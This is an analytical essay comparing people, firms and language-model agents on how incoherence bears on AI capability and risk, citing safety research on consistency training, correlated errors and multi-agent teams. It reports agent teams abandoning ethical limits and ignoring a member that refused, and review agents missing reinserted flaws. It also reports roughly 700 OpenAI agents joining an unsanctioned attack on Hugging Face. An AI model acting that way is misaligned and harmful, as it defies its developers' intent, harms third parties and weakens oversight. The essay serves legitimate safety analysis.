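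It made sense for the grocery shoppers to tolerate their inconsistencies, which cost them at most about $13 a month. A family could easily spend an hour or more comparing past receipts to save part of that. For the insurer, a pricing formula would probably have cost far less than its underwriters' disagreements did, but it hadn't compared the two because it didn't know it had a problem. So the fact that an agent lives with an inconsistency doesn't show that the inconsistency is worth keeping.

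### The coherence that large goals need

Large goals seem to require that the parts of an agent mostly don't undo one another's work, and that some aim lasts as long as the project does. Nokia's phone business is the clearest case where this was missing, though one failure is weak evidence. Large goals don't seem to require fully consistent choices, since almost nobody in these cases made them. A single fixed goal isn't required either, because firms are coalitions with several goals, and Intel did better after giving up the product that had defined it.

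Waste and abandonment affect a long project very differently. If a project needs ten years of full effort, an agent that wastes a tenth of its effort every year will finish in a little over eleven years. An agent that wastes nothing, but has a 10 percent chance each year of giving up for good, will finish only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Reducing the yearly chance of giving up to 2 percent raises the chance of finishing to 82 percent. A firm can replace a manager who loses interest, while a person working alone has to find the motivation again.

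## Where language-model agents differ from people and firms

People and firms may be evidence about how dangerous incoherent AI agents would be, as well as how capable. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the usual argument for AI catastrophe. In the resulting version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is valuable. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that people would want, and a corporation that cared only about revenue could do enormous harm. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual, so they should gradually take control of the future. Yet hardly anyone expects corporations to destroy humanity, so she thinks the argument proves too much.

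She considers three reasons why corporations might be less dangerous: the people in them can restrain them, they may not be smart enough, and they may not be coherent enough. If one of these is the explanation, the argument about AI has to include it, along with a reason to think AI is different. If incoherence keeps corporations in check, it might also restrain equally incoherent AI agents, but only while they stay incoherent.

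### Replies to the corporation argument

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that firms can't combine their members' abilities well enough to count as superintelligent. Firms do very well at work they can divide. Boeing, for example, designs a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Strategy is harder to divide. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would have lost at Go to the world champion, because it would not have played far above the level of its best player. Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that firms often seem to have worse strategic judgment than their own chief executives.

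Soares gave Grace a similar answer. He said that humans don't combine into superintelligent firms, and that if they did, he would indeed want someone to give those firms good values.

Adding people helps a firm less and less. Suppose, for example, that each employee proposes one plan, the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the firm always adopts the best. With 10 employees the best plan averages about 131, with 100 about 150, and with 1,000 about 165. These figures are optimistic because they assume that employees think independently and that managers recognize the best plan.

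AISafety.info, an introductory website, makes the point using philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Firms come closest to the collective kind, but no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. A commenter replied that a clever enough organization might make many ordinary minds work like one greater mind. Nothing rules this out, but Yudkowsky knows of no method for combining people's strategic judgment like this.

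His article also points out that firms have rivals of equal ability, since the other large firms, governments and trading partners they deal with are run by people who think as fast as their own managers. The law can also punish a firm's managers personally. An executive who had a competitor killed would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to the company. A superintelligence far ahead of every rival would face much weaker checks, which is a good reason not to expect it to behave like a firm. This reason applies less to today's agents, which have competitors of similar ability.

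Other critics of Grace think governments are a better comparison, because the greatest danger should come from the most powerful organizations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals despite conflicting departments and inconsistent budgets, and have apparently come close to using them. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever, but the record of governments is still less reassuring than that of corporations, which may have done less harm partly because governments restrain them.

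### How people, firms and agents compare

These replies are mostly about superintelligence. Current language-model agents already differ from people and firms in several ways:

| | People | Firms | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of inconsistency | Evolved shortcuts | Conflicting interests | Random sampling and the wording of prompts |
| Memory and continuity | A lifetime of memories | Staff, files and contracts | A limited history and saved notes |
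| Correction by outsiders | Family, colleagues and courts | Rivals, customers and regulators | Users and operators, who can stop the agent |
| Selection pressure | Evolution, over many generations | Competition, over years | Training and competition, over months |
| Deliberate change | Difficult | Easier for rules than for people | Direct, through training |
| Copying | Impossible | Partial, through new branches | Exact and cheap |
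| Speed | Human | Human at each step | Often much faster |

An agent's answers vary partly because the model picks each word at random from the likely ones. They also vary with the wording of the prompt, and much of this variation is systematic. *SyPS* (2026) measures how wording affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It reports that models often became more affirming when a prompt asked for validation or applied emotional pressure, and less so when it encouraged independent judgment. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes such changes as a sign that some bad behavior comes from superficial features of the prompt rather than from a stable inability or preference.

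Agents are easier to exploit than people because a customer who finds wording that wins a discount from one copy of an agent can use it on all the others. But agents are also easier to protect, because an operator can control much of what they read.

Memory is a greater weakness in language-model agents than in people. Someone who wants to become a senator remembers the plan from day to day, and so do the people who have promised to help. An agent may start each task with no record of the last one unless somebody saves notes for it, which is a reason to doubt that it would pursue a private goal for years. It still could, because training can build a tendency into a model that would appear in every task without the agent having to remember anything.

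An agent without memory also can't learn from its losses. Most of the people in the arbitrage experiments stopped reversing their preferences after a few losing trades. An agent that started fresh each time would accept the hundredth bad trade as readily as the first until a developer noticed.

### Correction by outsiders and by other agents

Operators have more control over an agent than employers have over employees. They can save its messages, rerun a situation with one detail changed, and switch it off. This should make the agent easier to correct if someone is monitoring it.

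Agents that work together are less reliable at correcting one another. Shen, Zhu, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared single agents with teams in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), using 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. They based ten of the tasks on cases that American regulators had brought against companies. For example, Countrywide Financial had pursued market share and profits through discriminatory lending, and in the task based on its case, a regional bank wants to increase both.

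Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers scored mainly by how well the results followed Anthropic's published principles for the model. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, and it fell to 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. When one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Agents in a team also tended to concentrate on their own part of the problem and lose sight of ethical limits on the whole.

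A language model scored the proposals, but human ratings of 74 of them showed the same gap. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model has this gap. Still, the result is a reason not to take comfort in incoherence, because the teams drifted further from their developer's intentions while becoming more effective.

### Selection and training

Evolution and markets change people and firms slowly, and an inconsistent firm can survive for decades if its rivals are no better. By contrast, developers test and adjust a model constantly during training and soon replace it. This process could remove incoherence much faster than evolution or markets do, but only if it rewards coherence.

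Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard training usually doesn't, at least directly. It scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving two answers that look good alone but conflict with each other. Training on human ratings can even reward inconsistency, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. Pres and colleagues propose scoring related answers together. One version of their objective is:

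Score = L + λ × E[φ]

L measures how good the answers are individually. φ is 0 when two related answers fit together and −1 when they conflict, E[φ] is the average of φ, and λ sets how much consistency counts. If a model's advice changes with the wording of the question in 34 percent of cases, E[φ] is −0.34, and reducing the rate to 7 percent raises it to −0.07. L is necessary because a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving the same answer to everything.

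Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a simple form of consistency training on Google's models. They added a remark to multiple-choice questions saying that the user liked a particular wrong answer, then trained each model to respond as it had without the remark. On new questions, the models went along with the user's wrong suggestion less often, and their accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

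A second method trained a model's internal activity to match its activity on the plain question, and it worked about as well against sycophancy. In a preliminary test, the researchers copied the activity directly from the plain-question run into the run that included the user's suggestion. This raised the rate at which a small model resisted the suggestion from 49 percent to 86 percent.

Developers can retrain a language model to make it more consistent, but nobody can do this to a physician. McNeil and colleagues could only suggest telling doctors about framing effects. A firm can change its rules, but it can't directly change how its employees' brains work. The persistence of human inconsistency is therefore weak evidence that AI agents will stay inconsistent.

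Consistency training has limits too. It teaches a model to repeat its usual answer, even if that answer is wrong, and developers have to think of the kinds of inconsistency they want to remove. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which it made sycophancy worse. Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant wording makes its choices more consistent but doesn't give it a single lasting goal, so successful training would not make the paperclip story much more likely.

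### Copies that share mistakes

An operator who likes an agent's work can run a thousand copies of the agent. Yudkowsky considers this one advantage a superintelligence would have over a firm, since perfectly cooperative copies would avoid the conflicts that divide employees. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player used. Three copies of a model judged each player, so that one copy could be right where another was wrong. For players who had received a hint, the results were:

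| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three are wrong, if mistakes were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three are wrong, observed | 16% | 9% |
| Number of independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row comes from the formula n = ln(chance that all are wrong) / ln(chance that one is wrong), which gives 3 for three independent observers and 1 for observers who always fail together. Opus 5.5 made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5.4-mini, but adding two more copies of it helped very little. A better model seems to make fewer of the unsure mistakes, which differ between copies, but still make the confident ones, which every copy repeats. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misjudged a player, three others did too 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Making Opus 5.5 reason for much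 longer did not help.

The Hanabi results also imply bounds on error incoherence, which for a question with two answers is the chance that a second run is right when the first was wrong. It was at least 30 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and at most 22 percent for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, the more accurate model, therefore failed less randomly on this task, contrary to the idea that failures become more random as models improve. But this is only one task, and the two models come from different companies.

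People also share mistakes, but their shared mistakes seem to decline more as accuracy improves. Beaumaster and Schrater studied people judging emotions in film clips and forecasting events. In both tasks, three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their mistakes were independent. But among more accurate people, shared failures fell roughly in proportion to individual mistakes, whereas between the two models, individual mistakes fell by about two-thirds and shared failures by less than half. Forecasters with the same training did not share extra errors, although those who could see one another's forecasts did.

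### Choosing different models

An operator could use models from different companies, as a firm might hire people from different schools. In the Hanabi experiment, a mixed team of four Claude models did slightly better than copies of Opus 5.5, although its members were less accurate on average. But different models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent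 for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

Forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The effect on averaging follows from a formula. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of their errors has correlation r, the variance of their average, as a share of one forecaster's variance, is:

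r + (1 − r) / n

Averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 removes about 53 percent of the variance, while averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15 percent. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research.

Shared mistakes can also affect people outside the team. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If employers ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but shared mistakes also make it harder for an applicant whom one model underrates to find an employer that disagrees.

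### When shared mistakes help

Shared mistakes are not always worse than independent ones. Beaumaster and Schrater give an example with two judgments that are each wrong 20 percent of the time:

| | Independent mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The job fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| The job fails if either is wrong | 36% | 20% |

The first row describes a worker and a reviewer, where the reviewer helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the worker. The second row describes two agents that each build a part of the same machine. One bad part ruins a machine, so it is better for both agents to fail on the same machine than on two different ones. Copies are therefore poor reviewers of one another's work, but their shared mistakes do less damage, and can even help, when every part of a job has to succeed.

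*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that having agents write and review code in teams reduced security flaws by up to 50 percent overall, but some kinds of flaw became more common from one round to the next. Once the reviewing agents had judged the code ready for use, they missed flaws that the writing agent put back in. Many of these blind spots appeared across different models, so changing the reviewer would not necessarily have helped.

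Agents that behave differently can still have a large effect together. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were in contact during a test joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Tens of thousands of agents had started the test. The agents diverged from their assigned task and from one another, but enough of them cooperated to do something OpenAI had not intended. METR found that agents in the group reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Disagreement among the agents did not prevent this cooperation, so anyone who relies on incoherence for safety has to explain why it would do so in other cases.

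### Speed

A firm can do many things at once, but it can't do any single step faster than a person can. A hundred accountants can audit a hundred branches in a week, but they can't audit one branch in a second. This slowness gives courts, regulators and competitors time to respond.

An agent's speed helps it recover from mistakes, because it can check its work or start again within minutes. Its speed also allows more damage before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose a clerk approves 40 refunds a day and a supervisor reviews them every five days. If the clerk misunderstands the rules, 200 refunds go out before the review. An agent that approves 4,000 a day would send out 20,000. The company could use another agent to check each refund immediately, but that agent may share the misunderstanding.

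Intel could spend almost a year debating what to do about memory chips because its rivals also moved at human speed. An agent that acts faster than a person, but whose surroundings correct it no faster, would have time to make many more mistakes before being corrected. The fact that people survive despite their inconsistencies is therefore less reassuring about agents than it looks.

### Choosing a reference class

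Yudkowsky warns in his article that using corporations to draw conclusions about superintelligence can become "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to the comparison that suits it. Language-model agents resemble several kinds of things, and each comparison suggests a different future for them.

If agents turn out like animals, they will have many separate tendencies rather than a single ruling goal, and more intelligence may not give them much more control over others. Grace observes that elephants do not rule gnats. But people came to dominate other animals without becoming fully coherent, and AI agents, unlike animals, have developers who can retrain them.

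If agents resemble trained human experts, they will be excellent at whatever their training rewards and inconsistent elsewhere. Physicians learn to treat cancer, for example, but medical school doesn't stop framing effects from influencing their judgment. The comparison fits current models fairly well, because developers have mostly trained them one answer at a time. It would fit less well if training for consistency became common.

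Firms are the natural comparison for teams of agents with different roles. If such teams behave like firms, we would expect them to achieve a lot while losing information between their parts, and outside pressure to stop their worst behavior. The comparison is weakest on the last point, because the rivals and laws that restrain executives may restrain software less.

Of the reference classes for AI agents, earlier software suggests the most coherence. A chess program tries to win for as long as the game lasts, and every copy has the same faults until someone fixes them. Chess programs also kept improving past human level. Grace notes that they reached amateur strength in the 1950s, roughly when research began, and the level of the world champion in 1997. If agents follow this pattern, human-like inconsistency may be only a stage in their development. The vending machine simulation offers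 some support for this, since newer models stopped collapsing partway through. But a chess program gets its goal from a short rule that defines winning, and nobody has written such a rule for running a company or giving medical advice.

The best reference class depends on what someone wants to predict. Human behavior is enough to show that a capable agent can make inconsistent choices. The record of earlier models is a better guide to how long AI agents will keep making them, because that depends largely on training. Shared software faults are a better guide than the habits of human colleagues to whether a second agent will catch the first one's mistake.
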